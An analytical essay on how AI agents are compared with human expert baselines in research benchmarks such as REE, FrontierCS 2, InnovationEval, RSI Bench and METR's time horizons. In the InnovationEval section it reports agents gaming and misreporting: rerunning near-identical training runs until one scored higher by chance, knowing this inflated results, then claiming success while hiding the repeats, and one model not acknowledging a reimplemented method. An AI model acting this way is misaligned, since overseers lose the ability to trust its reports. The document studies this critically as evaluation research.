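Publication also selects for success. Researchers who try ten ideas write up the one that worked, and those whose ideas all fail may publish nothing. METR left failed attempts out of its task lengths, but it knew how many there were, whereas the number of failed attempts behind a published method is usually unknown. The human score is in effect a best-of-k score with an unknown *k*, so the standard could be far above what most experts would achieve on the same problem.

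The human score published in a paper is partly due to luck, so evaluators who copy it set the standard slightly too high. They can correct this by running the original code on new data.

The authors also chose the problem, perhaps because they had an idea that suited it, and they decided which measurements to report. An agent has to work on the problem it is given, which is a disadvantage. But the agent learns from the task that an improvement is possible, and sometimes where in the code to look for it, which the authors had to find out for themselves.

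Finally, an agent's training data may include the published method and later work on it. The sources for FrontierCS 2 range from a 2008 paper on software testing to papers from 2026. For the 2008 paper, an agent can draw on 18 years of later work that its authors didn't have. The newest papers may not reflect human work alone, because their authors may have used AI.

The comparison also depends on who implemented the published method. According to Mang and colleagues, the baseline in another benchmark, RSI-Forge, is an agent's reimplementation of each paper's method. *RSI-Forge* (2026) acknowledges that its tasks are adapted to limited computing power, so beating the reproduced baseline does not show an advance on the original problem. A method designed for large training runs may have little advantage in a small one.

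### Improving a working scientific program

*REE* (Research Entrance Exam; Xuan, 2026) presents a benchmark of 100 open-ended problems from active research in 23 scientific domains. Experts in each field reviewed the problems individually. The agent receives a working starter solution and has up to 12 hours to improve it. The human standard is an established expert solution from the field, which Xuan evaluated under conditions comparable to the agent's.

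Claude Opus 5.5 beat the expert solution on 86 per cent of the problems and GPT-6.1 Sol on 81 per cent. On average, both were ahead within the first two hours. EconoTimes' *Claude Opus 5.5 Outperformed Expert Solutions* (2026) adds that GLM-5.3 won on 67 problems and Grok 4.7 on 61. Hidden test cases determined the scores, so the agents could not simply fit their programs to the data they had. Opus 5.5 won by more than five points on 72 problems, which was most of its wins.

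Each agent had only one run per problem. The standard error of a result of 86 out of 100 is about 3.5 percentage points, so the five-point difference between the two leading agents is too small to rank them. An error of that size is far too small to change the main finding that both agents usually beat the expert solution.

In one respect, this result is stronger than the agents' early lead on RE-Bench, because on REE the agents overtook finished work. Their early lead on RE-Bench was over people who had spent most of their two hours getting to know the task.

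But the experts who wrote that work probably had a different goal from the agents. An established method has to be useful on many datasets, whereas an agent with 12 hours and development data can adapt it to one. Xuan found that the agents' best solutions mostly tailored or combined established methods. A human specialist could do the same with 12 hours and the same starter solution, and might also beat the established method on most problems. REE shows that agents can quickly improve on accepted practice in many fields, which is valuable, but it doesn't show that they do so better than a person would.

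REE also leaves out research that needs physical experiments, new data or human judgement of the results, as EconoTimes points out.

*Singularity-Bench* (2026) reports a similar result on six larger engineering tasks, with Opus 5.5 matching or exceeding the human-built references on all six. Opus 5.5 scored 1.25 on the benchmark's index, while the other ten agents averaged 0.60. Even the best agents' raw scores left much room for improvement, so the human references were well short of the best possible solutions.

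### Rebuilding a deleted contribution

FrontierCS 2 uses the code that researchers released with their papers as the human standard. Its designers delete the part that implements a paper's contribution and ask an agent to write a better replacement. The benchmark has 48 tasks in 13 areas of computer science. Some tasks share a source, and one is an original code-breaking challenge.

One task comes from SVG-EAR, a method that speeds up AI video generation by calculating some parts of a computationally heavy step exactly and estimating the rest. Mang and colleagues deleted the central component and three of its routines. The remaining code still calls the missing functions, and the agent may edit only the files that contained them. The agent has five hours and no internet access, so it cannot download the original.

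During the run, the agent can submit patches (sets of changes to the code) and see how they score on a development set. It then names one patch as final, and the judge scores only that patch, using workloads that include new cases, such as different random seeds or input graphs. Mang and colleagues leave the choice of patch to the agent because they regard it as part of a researcher's work. This avoids the advantage that best-of-k scoring gives an agent that cannot recognise its own best solution.

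To pass, the patch has to meet every threshold on every workload. For SVG-EAR, it must keep three measures of picture quality within narrow bands around the paper's results and take at most 0.96 times as long as the paper's own code, so an agent that restored the deleted code perfectly would fail.

Opus 5.5 passed 28 of its 48 runs (58 per cent). None of the 12 agents in the original evaluation passed any of 16 tasks. Faisal (2026), in *AI Agents Beat Published Researchers' Code in 28 of 48 Tests*, reports that two Gemini 4 models each passed 26 tasks on a later leaderboard. With one run per task, a difference of two passes means little. The 95 per cent confidence interval for 28 out of 48 is about 44 to 71 per cent.

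The pass rule could explain much of the difference between 58 per cent here and 86 per cent on REE. Mang and colleagues count 115 requirements, or about 2.4 per task, after merging measures that every run met or missed together. An agent with an 80 per cent chance of meeting each requirement would pass 64 per cent of tasks with two independent requirements and 51 per cent of tasks with three. Good patches probably tend to do well on several measures at once, which would make the drop smaller. Still, most runs that beat the authors' overall score failed on at least one measure or workload.

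The rule also judges the agent by the original researchers' priorities. On SVG-EAR, GPT-6 Astra measured the estimation error directly instead of predicting it and corrected a bias in the paper's estimate. It generated videos faster on every test clip, and the results were, on average, closer to the exact calculation. It failed because picture quality missed the threshold on two clips, though a user might well prefer its version.

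Another task was to improve BBQ, a circuit that decides which data packet a network device sends next. Opus 5.5 moved all the circuit's counters from memory into registers, which are faster. It passed with the highest score, but its circuit was among the largest and cannot handle queues as large as those BBQ was meant for. The score rewarded speed and ignored size, whereas BBQ's original engineers had to consider both.

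Memory of the papers cannot explain all the agents' successes. In a task on private database lookups, Muse Wonder 1.0 replaced most of the values in each server reply with two checksums, an idea from disk storage that the authors' code did not use. This shrank the lookups by 27 per cent, according to Faisal. Most agents passed the task, but no other agent came close to that reduction. The pass rate counts every passing agent the same, so Mang and colleagues discovered the idea only by reading the patches.

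### Finding a method the agent has not seen

Agents did much worse when Epoch AI asked them to come up with the research idea themselves. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reports the first results of InnovationEval, in which an agent must invent a technique for post-training, the later stage of training in which developers improve an existing model. The human standard is Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a technique in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. The SDPO paper was so recent that neither of the two models in the main test had been exposed to it.

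Epoch AI gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each 3,000 hours of GPU time and a strong existing method to improve on, without internet access. It then calculated how much of SDPO's improvement over that method each model had achieved. RE-Bench normalises its scores in the same way, but it sets 0 at a poor starting solution and 1 at a task author's solution. Epoch AI set 0 at the strong existing method and 1 at SDPO, a successful piece of research.

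On a generous reading, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35 per cent of the gain. However, its method made training much slower. When Owen and Bye compared scores after similar clock time and counted only the legitimate part of the method, the figure fell to 15 per cent. Even that gain seems to have come from copying earlier techniques. Fable 5's method did not improve performance.

Both agents still reported success. They had repeated nearly identical training runs until one scored better by chance, and their reasoning shows they knew this would inflate the results. Fable 5 mentioned the repeats only in passing, and GPT-5.6 Sol did not mention them. Human researchers can also report their luckiest run, which is another reason to rerun published methods before using them as a standard.

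The result is striking, but the human standard is a single successful method, SDPO. The agents had to match it without knowing which of many possible directions would work. If Epoch AI had given the same assignment to several human teams, most would probably have failed to match SDPO's gain too. A score of 15 per cent therefore shows that the agent fell far short of a good paper, but it does not show how the agent compares with a typical researcher who has the same resources.

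### Why the verdicts differ

| Benchmark | What the agent starts with | Human standard | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|
| REE | A working solution | An established expert solution | Higher score on 86 of 100 problems |
| FrontierCS 2 | A codebase without the paper's contribution | The authors' own code | All thresholds met on 28 of 48 tasks |
| InnovationEval | A strong existing method | A recent method unknown to the models | 15 per cent of the human gain |

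Differences between the models explain some of this. GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, is older than GPT-6.1 Sol, which did so well on REE. But task design probably matters more.

An agent's chance of beating the human standard depends on how far below it the agent starts and how many known improvements separate the two. In *CIFAR speedruns*, for example, participants train a small image-recognition model as fast as possible. In the post *fable is sota at cifar speedrun and specification gaming*, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT 5.5 could not improve on the record solution, which took 1.98 seconds, so the evaluators started them from an older solution that took 2.59 seconds. An agent that cut this to 2.10 seconds would have reduced the time by 19 per cent but still missed the record.

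At the other extreme, the agent can start from the human standard itself. OpenRSI is building an index that scores agents against the human recipe they begin with, so any improvement, however small, counts as a win over people. Some of its sample tasks allow about 20,000 hours on H100s, a type of AI chip, for one run. REE's 12 hours of clock time probably involve far less chip time.

The assignments also differ in how much of the research somebody has already done. In FrontierCS 2, the agent knows which functions to write, which files to change and which measurements count. In REE, it has a defined problem and a working program. Both resemble the work that follows a decision about what to try. InnovationEval leaves that decision to the agent, and a wrong choice can use up most of the GPU time.

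Agents are also at a disadvantage when they don't know the published solution, and Epoch AI tested how much this mattered. Two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, had probably seen the SDPO paper in training. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score of any agent with a partial reimplementation of SDPO that it did not acknowledge. Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO but dropped it after several disappointing experiments. Epoch AI also gave Fable 5 the text of the paper. None of the three models matched the original result, which suggests that agents had trouble making the idea work as well as coming up with it.

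Comparing Fable 5 with and without the paper is a cleaner way to measure how much knowing the answer helps, because only the information changes. GPT-6 Astra's higher score doesn't show exactly how much it helps, because newer models are also better in other ways.

Evaluators can keep answers out of a model's training data by using problems whose solutions haven't been published. First Proof Project's *Third Batch Benchmark* (2026) used ten research problems in mathematics that people had solved privately. The organisers planned to publish the human solutions with the results, after which later models could train on them. The problems are still selected for human success, because somebody had already solved each one.

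### A scale without a human score

*Introducing RSI Bench* (Yi and Gosai, 2026) presents a benchmark from the company Scale AI that has no human standard. RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that helps to build better AI. About 60 researchers contributed 45 tasks from AI development. Each task has a working baseline, which scores 0, and a theoretical best result, which scores 100. An agent has a fixed budget of up to 12 hours on an H100 chip and makes three attempts, and its score is their average rather than the best.

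GPT-6.2 Astra led with 29.7 per cent, and Opus 5.5 was among three models at 25 to 26 per cent. These scores do not mean that people would do better, even though they look low next to Opus 5.5's results on REE. In Yi and Gosai's example, the baseline solves 11 per cent of a set of problems and an agent solves 74 per cent. The agent scores 71 because it gained 63 of the 89 percentage points between the baseline and a perfect result. The table adds three invented results for a human expert on the same task.

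| Problems the expert solves | Expert's score on the RSI Bench scale | Agent's gain as a share of the expert's | Who wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 per cent | 33 | 217 per cent | Agent |
| 80 per cent | 78 | 91 per cent | Expert |
| 95 per cent | 94 | 75 per cent | Expert |

The agent's score is 71 in every row. Without a human result, readers cannot tell which row they are in.

A perfect score may also be impossible, as Yi and Gosai acknowledge. They give zero loss as one example of a theoretical best, but no model can predict every word of ordinary text. If an agent lowers the loss from a baseline of 3.0 to 2.8, it has closed 7 per cent of the gap to zero. If no method could get below 2.5, the agent has achieved 40 per cent of the possible reduction. This may partly explain why no model averaged more than 6.2 per cent on the pre-training tasks, where loss is the usual measure. RE-Bench partly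 avoids the problem by subtracting 1.5 from the loss before taking the logarithm.

Task selection lowers the agents' scores further. Before accepting a task, Scale's reviewers check that it is still hard for frontier models, but not how hard it is for people. They would therefore reject a task that is hard for experts but easy for agents, and could accept one that is easy for experts but hard for agents.

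The scale is better suited to comparing models with one another. GPT-6 Astra scored 24.9, and GPT-6.2 Astra, released about a month later, scored 29.7. The same baselines and ceilings applied to both, so the improvement doesn't depend on what a human expert would have scored.

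## Whether the human advantage on longer work is real

Neither setup time nor best-of-k scoring can explain the experts' lead on RE-Bench at 32 hours. Recent agents usually match the experts' eight-hour average on those tasks, but they still do badly on some other long assignments. Long assignments tend to differ from short ones in several ways, and people may handle only some of those differences better than agents do.

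### Duration, feedback and freedom

Duration is the amount of work a task involves. Feedback is what the worker learns during the task about how well it is going. It is scarce when experiments take days, when the score is hidden (as in RE-Bench's Scaling Law Experiment), or when nobody is sure what a good result looks like. Freedom is the range of things the worker could try.

Long tasks often also lack clear feedback and involve many choices, but each of these three difficulties can occur without the others. Translating a large program into another programming language takes a long time, but tests give constant feedback and there is little to decide. Judging a philosophical argument may take ten minutes, but no test can confirm the verdict. Choosing a research topic can take just an afternoon, but there are thousands of options.

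If people are better at sustained work, their lead over agents should grow with task length, even when the goal is fixed and the score is always visible, and shrink when the job is divided into short pieces. If people are better at working without feedback, hiding the score should hurt agents more than people, even on ten-minute tasks. If people are better at choosing what to try, agents should catch up once they are told which approach to take, with task length and scoring unchanged.

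### Tasks that take a week

In November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues updated METR's time horizons. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that models such as GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length is doubling roughly every 3.6 months, a tenfold increase per year. Progress has been faster than some of METR's own staff expected. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, had put the longest horizon at the end of 2026 at about 24 hours, and Claude Opus 4.6 reached an estimated 12 hours within weeks of that forecast.

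A working week is longer than the 32 hours at which the RE-Bench experts outscored agents by two to one, but reaching a one-week time horizon is easier than beating an expert who has a week. To reach that horizon, an agent only has to meet a pass mark on half of its attempts, and its work isn't compared with the best a person could do in the same time.

METR also has few measured human times for tasks this long. METR (2026) expanded its suite from 170 to 228 tasks in January, but only 31 of the 228 took eight hours or more. The November update added tasks that METR estimated would take people far longer, according to Newsroom America.

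Such estimates could be too low or too high. People often underestimate how long a project will take, but an estimator who pictures an outsider learning the code from scratch may greatly overestimate the time a specialist would need. Opus 4.6's horizon was already very uncertain because it succeeded on so much of the suite that few tasks were hard enough to locate its limit. The 95 per cent confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. ErnestScribbler found that including the uncertainty in the human times makes intervals 14 per cent wider on average.

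If METR's estimates of task length were twice too high for every task, agents would reach a true horizon of one week only one doubling, or 3.6 months, later than METR's estimates imply. An error that grew with task length would matter more because it would also change the doubling time. Suppose METR is right about one-hour tasks but estimates 40 hours for tasks that really take 20. At METR's rate, agents need about 19 months to get from one hour to 40, which is 5.3 doublings. If they really got from one hour to 20, they made 4.3 doublings in that time, or one every 4.4 months instead of every 3.6.

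The original suite contained only tasks that code could score. On such tasks, duration was a serious obstacle for agents in 2024 and is a much smaller one now.

### Whether longer tasks are harder for AI

METR's time-horizon formula assumes that difficulty for AI rises in a straight line with the logarithm of human time. Fithian replaced the straight line with a spline, a flexible curve made of smoothly joined pieces. The analysis also uses item response theory, a method from educational testing that works out how able the test-takers are and how hard the questions are from the pattern of right and wrong answers. In its simplest form, a model of this kind is

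probability of success = σ(*a* × (*θ* − *f*(log *t*)))

σ is the same S-shaped function as before, *θ* is the AI system's ability, *t* is the human time for the task, and *a* determines how sharply success falls as tasks get harder. The curve *f* converts human time into difficulty for AI. METR's assumption makes *f* a straight line, whereas Fithian estimates its shape from the data. Fithian's horizons were better than METR's at predicting results left out of the fitting.

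The curve is close to a straight line, except for a nearly flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes. So a task that takes people eight hours does tend to be harder for AI than one that takes them an hour.

This result is harder to interpret because the curve relies on guessed times for the longest tasks. An estimator may assign more hours to a task that looks difficult, and the estimate could then track difficulty for AI better than a measured time would. Longer tasks may also offer less feedback and more choices, and a curve based only on human time cannot separate these effects.

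Long tasks are harder for people too, so a human advantage exists only if AI success falls faster with task length than human success does. GPT-5 fell behind METR's baseliners only on tasks longer than 4.5 hours, which is consistent with a human advantage.

The time a task takes humans is an even poorer guide to how well agents will do when comparing different kinds of work. METR found similar time horizons for mathematics and software, but horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that require a model to use a computer by looking at the screen, partly because the models perceived images poorly. Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world was about two minutes. On SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of freelance programming jobs, OpenAI found no correlation between a job's price and a model's success rate, although the price should roughly reflect the hours an engineer would need.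 An agent can therefore fail at a long job for reasons unrelated to the job's length.

### When code passes the tests and a reviewer rejects it

METR's *Research Update* from August 2025 gives an early example of a gap that does not depend on task length. An agent based on Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks from two large open-source projects. The original developers had needed between 20 minutes and four hours for each, averaging 1.3 hours. METR first checked the agent's code with the developers' own tests, which the agent had not seen. Its staff then read one solution for each of 15 tasks and judged whether a maintainer could add it to the project without substantial extra work.

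The agent passed the tests 38 per cent of the time, but METR considered none of the 15 solutions ready to use, including the four that had passed. Those four all lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, and one contained a serious error that the developers' tests had missed. METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to repair a solution that had passed, about a third of the time the original developers spent on the whole task.

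Four solutions is a small sample. Even if half of all passing solutions were good enough, all four would fall short about 6 per cent of the time. But the direction of the result has held with stronger models, since maintainers would reject about half of recent agents' passing solutions on a similar benchmark.

The human standard in this experiment favoured people. METR compared the agent's code with code that the projects had already accepted, perhaps after several rounds of comments from other developers, while the agent got one attempt and no comments. Both projects also have unusually strict rules on testing and documentation. A skilled programmer contributing for the first time might well have had a solution sent back, but METR did not test any such programmers. However, the agent could read the whole codebase, and METR's staff checked that the tasks required no private information.

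Witkin also cites METR's original paper, in which Kwa and colleagues rated their tasks on 16 factors that make work "messy", such as scarce resources, mistakes that are hard to undo, and environments that change by themselves. On the messier half of the tasks, no model available in early 2025 succeeded more than 30 per cent of the time. Witkin regards this as the more realistic measure of AI ability. But if messy tasks are also longer, some of the difficulty comes from their length. The 30 per cent figure also has no matching human success rate.

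Figures from AI companies indicate a much larger gap in everyday work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons extrapolated from METR's data with OpenAI's and Google's estimates for tasks inside the companies. For the best models of September 2026, the extrapolated horizon is 26.7 hours at an 80 per cent success rate, which Naam calculates is 133 times OpenAI's internal figure and 177 times Google's. That puts the internal horizons at roughly 12 and 9 minutes. When Naam compares estimates for the same models, the ratios fall to 33 and 41.

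Errors in METR's human times alone can't easily explain a gap this large. But the internal tasks are much less tidy than METR's. Employees often leave out context that a colleague would know, the goal may be vague, and some requests may be impossible. There is also no evidence that people would complete 80 per cent of the same requests on the first attempt, since METR's baseliners often failed even on METR's tasks.

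### Designing evaluations and rating arguments

METR's November update includes two tasks that depend on judgement. On one of them, evaluation design, METR's staff considered none of the models' designs useful. Yet according to Newsroom America, METR places newer models such as Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. These two assessments are compatible if a design can be competent without being something METR would want to build. Unlike Newsroom America, Faisal reports that no model cleared the bar on judgement-heavy work.

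Usefulness to METR depends heavily on context. METR's researchers know which evaluations they already have, which ideas they have tried and abandoned, how much they can spend on baseliners, and which risks their colleagues worry about most. A model that lacks this knowledge may propose a sound evaluation that METR built last year. The proposal would fail because the model lacked context, which is also why METR's contractors were slow on METR's own code repository.

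Interpreting the result also requires a human success rate. Most research ideas, even from good researchers, are probably not worth pursuing. If 5 per cent of an able outsider's ideas would be useful to METR, a set of 20 would contain no useful idea 36 per cent of the time. With 60 ideas, the chance falls to 5 per cent. Zero useful designs is therefore strong evidence of a human advantage only if the models produced many designs and outsiders with the same briefing did better. Neither news report mentions such outsiders.

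In the other task, models rated philosophical arguments and did worse than people. METR probably used the Language Model Conceptual Argumentation (LMCA) dataset, one of the five tasks in its September evaluation of Opus 5.5 (METR, 2026). Anthropic says LMCA measures conceptual reasoning, which it describes as thinking about questions where evidence is limited and nobody can verify the answer, so people have to rely on argument.

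Each item in *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (2026) consists of a text that defends a position, on a subject such as decision theory, ethics or AI safety, and a critique of it. Experts rate the critique's overall quality and six specific properties: centrality (how important the attacked point is to the position), strength (how successfully the critique attacks that point), correctness, clarity, "dead weight" (the share of the critique that is beside the point) and whether it sticks to a single issue. The original dataset has 951 rated critiques. Epoch AI describes a larger version with 1,461 critiques of 560 positions and 2,140 expert ratings.

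A model rates the same critiques, and its score depends on how closely it agrees with the experts. Epoch AI reports the correlation between the overall ratings. *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026) gives a more detailed measure, in which Δ is the difference between the model's rating and that of a reference expert on a scale from 0 to 1:

loss = 0.5 × |Δ overall| + 0.2 × |Δ (centrality × strength)| + 0.1 × |Δ clarity| + 0.1 × |Δ correctness| + 0.05 × |Δ dead weight| + 0.05 × |Δ single issue|

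If the expert rates the critique's clarity below 0.5, only the overall and clarity ratings count, with equal weight. Suppose the expert gives a clear critique 0.6 overall, 0.8 for centrality and 0.5 for strength, while the model gives it 0.8, 0.8 and 0.75. If their other ratings match, the loss is 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.14.

Rating critiques is a useful task because it separates the effect of feedback from that of duration. Each rating probably takes minutes and involves no choice of project, so a human lead cannot come from endurance or better project choice.

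But the measure rewards agreement with particular experts, and people who work together may share standards that outsiders don't know. Suppose half of the variation in the experts' ratings reflects the real quality of the critiques, a fifth reflects tastes the experts share, and the rest is individual. The ratings of any two of these experts would have a correlation of 0.7. An outsider who judges quality just as well but has different tastes would have a correlation of only 0.5 with either expert, and so would seem a much worse judge. A model is in the outsider's position unless it sees enough of the experts' ratings to learn their tastes.

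A human score also requires a second expert to rate the same critique. The larger version of the dataset has 679 more ratings than critiques, so fewer than half of the critiques can have a second rating. To compare models with people fairly, evaluators would have to score both on the same critiques and against the same expert.

Scores on the dataset also rise with models' general capabilities, so any weakness in conceptual reasoning seems to shrink as models improve at other things.

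### Two unpublished research questions

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* reports the most direct test of giving an agent freedom. Kirgis and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers. One was about the personas that language models adopt and how to control them. The other was about detecting when a model built for tables of data is given data unlike what it was built for. The agent had six days for each paper, $3,000 to spend on the language model, extra money for GPUs, and internet access. Researchers who wrote the original papers then reviewed the results as they would for NeurIPS, a leading AI conference.

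Both reviewers clearly rejected the agent's papers, giving the one on personas a 2 and the one on tabular data a 1 on a scale from 1 to 6. Yet the agent did all the engineering without help, apart from one bug in its scaffold that the researchers fixed. It ran hundreds of experiments and repaired rented machines that kept crashing. The researchers had surveyed 12 of their collaborators beforehand, and nine of the 11 who answered the question about engineering expected the agent to get stuck in errors it could not resolve.

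The agent's initial ideas were also good, and both reviewers noted that its hypotheses resembled their own early approaches. But it tested them on small or artificial datasets, abandoned them when the first results were disappointing, and moved on to less ambitious ideas. On the personas project, it planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five.

More feedback did not solve this. Automated reviewers repeatedly criticised the drafts and found many of the faults that the human experts later considered most serious. The agent responded by adding caveats and narrowing its claims, and it gave too much weight to the most lenient reviewer. The reviews listed serious and trivial faults side by side, so the agent had to judge for itself which ones mattered. A run with GPT-5.6 Sol and a different scaffold produced similar failures.

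The comparison with people is much less exact than the description of what went wrong. The original researchers had spent months on their questions, while the agent spent six days. They knew that an AI system had written the papers they were reviewing, and they may have preferred their own approach. Their own papers were also chosen for quality, whereas NeurIPS rejects most submissions. In earlier experiments, a second NeurIPS committee would have rejected about half of the papers the first accepted. A rejection alone would therefore not distinguish the agent from an ordinary researcher, although scores of 1 and 2 are unlikely to be due to bad luck alone.

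The shorter time is also unlikely to explain the failure, because the agent left much of its budget unused. It stopped exploring after five hours, so it probably would not have used six months well. Neither paper became acceptable even after the researchers extended the deadline by 24 hours.

### Skill or design

| Assignment | Length | Feedback available to the agent | Choices left to the agent | Result |
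|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | Eight hours | A visible score on most tasks | How to improve the score | Opus 4.6 reached the human average in 97 per cent of attempts |
| Open-source tasks (2025) | 1.3 hours on average for the developers | Its own tests | Details of the code | No solution ready to use |
| Rating arguments | Probably minutes | None | None | Worse than people |
| Unpublished research questions | Six days | Automated reviews | Hypotheses, data and methods | Both papers rejected |

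Agents did well on the long task with a visible score and badly on two much shorter tasks without one. The table mixes models from different years, but this pattern is hard to explain if duration is the main obstacle.

The best argument that people have a real advantage rests on the research projects, where the logs show faults in the agent's work that don't depend on any human score, such as dropping a promising hypothesis after one small experiment. Neither missing context nor missing engineering skill explains these faults well, because the agent thought of much the same hypotheses as the authors and could run every experiment it wanted. It lacked the judgement to choose a convincing experiment and to recognise when a result was too weak to publish. Knowing the right direction may not be enough, since Epoch AI's agents failed to match the human result on InnovationEval even with access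 to the idea.

Those who attribute the gap to study design can reply that insiders set the standard in each comparison. METR's staff decided what was useful to METR, the original authors reviewed competing answers to their own questions, and the open-source projects had already accepted the human code. None of these comparisons had equally skilled outsiders attempt the same assignment with the same information and time. When people and agents got the same instructions and the same visible score, as on RE-Bench, agents closed the gap within about two years.

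Current evidence suggests that task length alone no longer gives humans much of an advantage when code can check the work. Humans are probably better at choosing what to try, but nobody knows by how much. The evidence is weakest for tasks where feedback is scarce, because an agent that disagrees with a small group of experts can look the same as one with poor judgement.

Outside researchers could settle much of this by spending six days on the same unpublished questions, with reviewers who don't know which papers people wrote. If the outsiders also scored 1 and 2, the original authors' lead would mostly reflect their months of work and knowledge of the subject, but if the outsiders scored 4, the difference would be skill. Similarly, METR could give its internal notes to both the models and some outside researchers before asking them to design new evaluations. If the models' designs improved,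 that would suggest they had lacked context, while if the outsiders' designs were still better, that would suggest the outsiders had better judgement.

METR could isolate the effect of feedback in RE-Bench by hiding the score on a task such as Optimize a Kernel and disabling the participants' own timing tools. The task's length and the freedom it allows would stay the same, so if agents' scores dropped more than people's, it would mean that agents depend more on being able to measure their progress.

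## What a fair comparison would have to measure and report

People who say an agent has beaten human experts may mean that it is more skilled, is cheaper, or could replace the people who do the work now. Each claim needs a different human baseline.

| Claim | Suitable baseliners | What to hold equal | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent is more skilled | Experts of a stated level who know the test platform and have good reason to try hard | Information, announced time budget and number of attempts | Average score, and best-of-k with the same *k* |
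| The agent is cheaper | The contractors an employer would otherwise hire, with their usual tools | Quality of the finished work | Total cost of reaching that quality, including hardware, checking and failed attempts |
| The agent could replace an employee | The employees themselves, with all their context | The assignments, as they arrive at work | Share of the work that colleagues accept, and the time needed to repair the rest |

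Giving humans and agents identical conditions is not always fair. An agent can more easily match an employee who has no access to colleagues or old notes, but doing so would not show that the agent could do the employee's job. In a test of skill, banning preparation for both favours agents, because they have already learned much of the research literature in training.

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) compensated for this by treating people and models differently. Its eight AI research tasks measure how well a participant designs experiments and interprets the results. Jaffe and Sherburn paid each of 24 experts to spend 4 to 16 hours reading about the field and writing a short literature review before starting. People and models then had the same budget of 40 hours on an H100 chip, within 120 hours of clock time. The same AI model wrote the code for both, so programming skill should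 have mattered little.

The scoring rule favoured the experts. Jaffe and Sherburn used the best human attempt on each task as the baseline but averaged six runs for each model. With three experts per task, the best would typically score about 0.85 standard deviations above the average if their scores follow a normal distribution. Even so, the best experts needed 2.3 times as much computing for their experiments as Claude Opus 5.5 did to reach the same score (95 per cent confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37).

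The choice of measure can also change the apparent rate of progress. On the computing ratio, frontier models have doubled their standing relative to the experts every 3.0 months since December 2025. On final scores from the same runs, the doubling time is 14.6 months. A laboratory short of chips might care more about the computing ratio, while one that wants the best possible result might care more about the final score. Evaluators should choose their main measure before they see the results.

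### Who is cheaper

METR (2026), in a July note on measures of model ability, describes an agent and a person by the scores they reach after spending *x*, written *s*ₐ(*x*) and *s*ₕ(*x*). For a target score *s*, the relative cost is

human cost / agent cost = *s*ₕ⁻¹(*s*) / *s*ₐ⁻¹(*s*)

where *s*⁻¹ is the spending needed to reach the target. Take the person from the earlier example, who reaches 0.5 after six hours and 0.7 after eight, and the agent that reaches 0.5 after five hours and then stops improving. Suppose the person costs $80 an hour and the agent $10. A score of 0.5 then costs $480 from the person and $50 from the agent, a ratio of 9.6. But for a score of 0.7, the person is the only option, at $640. Evaluators therefore have to name the target score before they can say who is cheaper.

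In another July note, METR (2026) expresses the crossover as an "expenditure horizon", the budget at which people become more cost-effective than an agent. For the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, METR estimated horizons of $0 to $3,000 after more than $10,000 of agent runs.

For its human baseline, METR interviewed two frequent contributors instead of hiring baseliners. Their answers implied about 16 hours of work for each 1 per cent improvement, or $2,400 at $150 an hour. This method is cheap, but the human curve it produces is very rough. The agents' results also needed checking, because their best-so-far scores partly reflected lucky timings. When METR retested the final programs by GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, the apparent gains disappeared.

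### What to report about the people

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard for the reports that AI companies publish with new models. The standard covers benchmarks of chemical and biological capabilities, but McCaslin and colleagues expect it to be fairly straightforward to extend to areas such as AI self-improvement. Five of its items concern baselines.

| Item | Minimum | Full credit also requires |
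|---|---|---|
| Participants | Number and qualifications | How evaluators recruited them, and any likely bias |
| Human performance | Suitable summary statistics | Uncertainty, and any important differences between the human and AI tests |
| Test conditions | Time limit and available resources | Incentives, time actually spent, and any problems |
| Reason for having no human baseline | A brief justification | Supporting details, such as the estimated cost |
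| Alternative to a human baseline | Another way to interpret the score | Why the alternative is valid, and its main uncertainties |

Kwa and colleagues give the time limit for the RE-Bench baselines and mention AI tools, which meets the minimum for describing test conditions. Their description would not earn full credit because it leaves the bonuses unclear.

Several of these items draw on work by Wei and colleagues (2025) on human baselines. According to McCaslin and colleagues' summary of that work, samples are often too small, and evaluators should ideally use a power calculation to work out how many people they need to recruit to have a good chance of detecting a difference of a given size. Wei and colleagues also warn that companies sometimes describe a model as "above human average" without saying which humans they mean.

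Leaving out the human scores can have a large effect. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, applied the standard to three reports from spring 2025. Google DeepMind's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro compared the model only with earlier Gemini models. When Reed and colleagues added expert scores from other publications, Gemini outscored the experts on three tests and was plausibly level with them on the other three.

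However, their own comparison shows why evaluators should report differences between the human and AI tests. On a virology test, the experts had to identify every correct answer, while Gemini only had to pick one. OpenAI's o3 scored 59 per cent on an early version of the easier format and 44 per cent on the harder one. The difference in format could therefore account for a lead of about 15 points.

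For long research tasks, evaluators should also report whether any scores were taken partway through longer attempts, how many attempts each score is based on, whether waiting time counted, and what participants knew about their deadline.

### Lessons from uplift trials

Researchers who run trials of AI uplift have already faced many of these difficulties. Paskov and colleagues grouped the difficulties described by 16 specialists into ten problems, including recruitment and documentation. One specialist studying legal work used law students because practising lawyers cost too much. Published results often omit whether participants had a day or a week. Participants also know whether they have AI, so their expectations can affect how they work.

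A large bonus encourages people to try hard, but it can also give those who must work without AI a reason to use it secretly. The specialists suggested lending participants restricted laptops, or offering an amnesty afterwards so that people who broke the rules could admit it and researchers could exclude their data.

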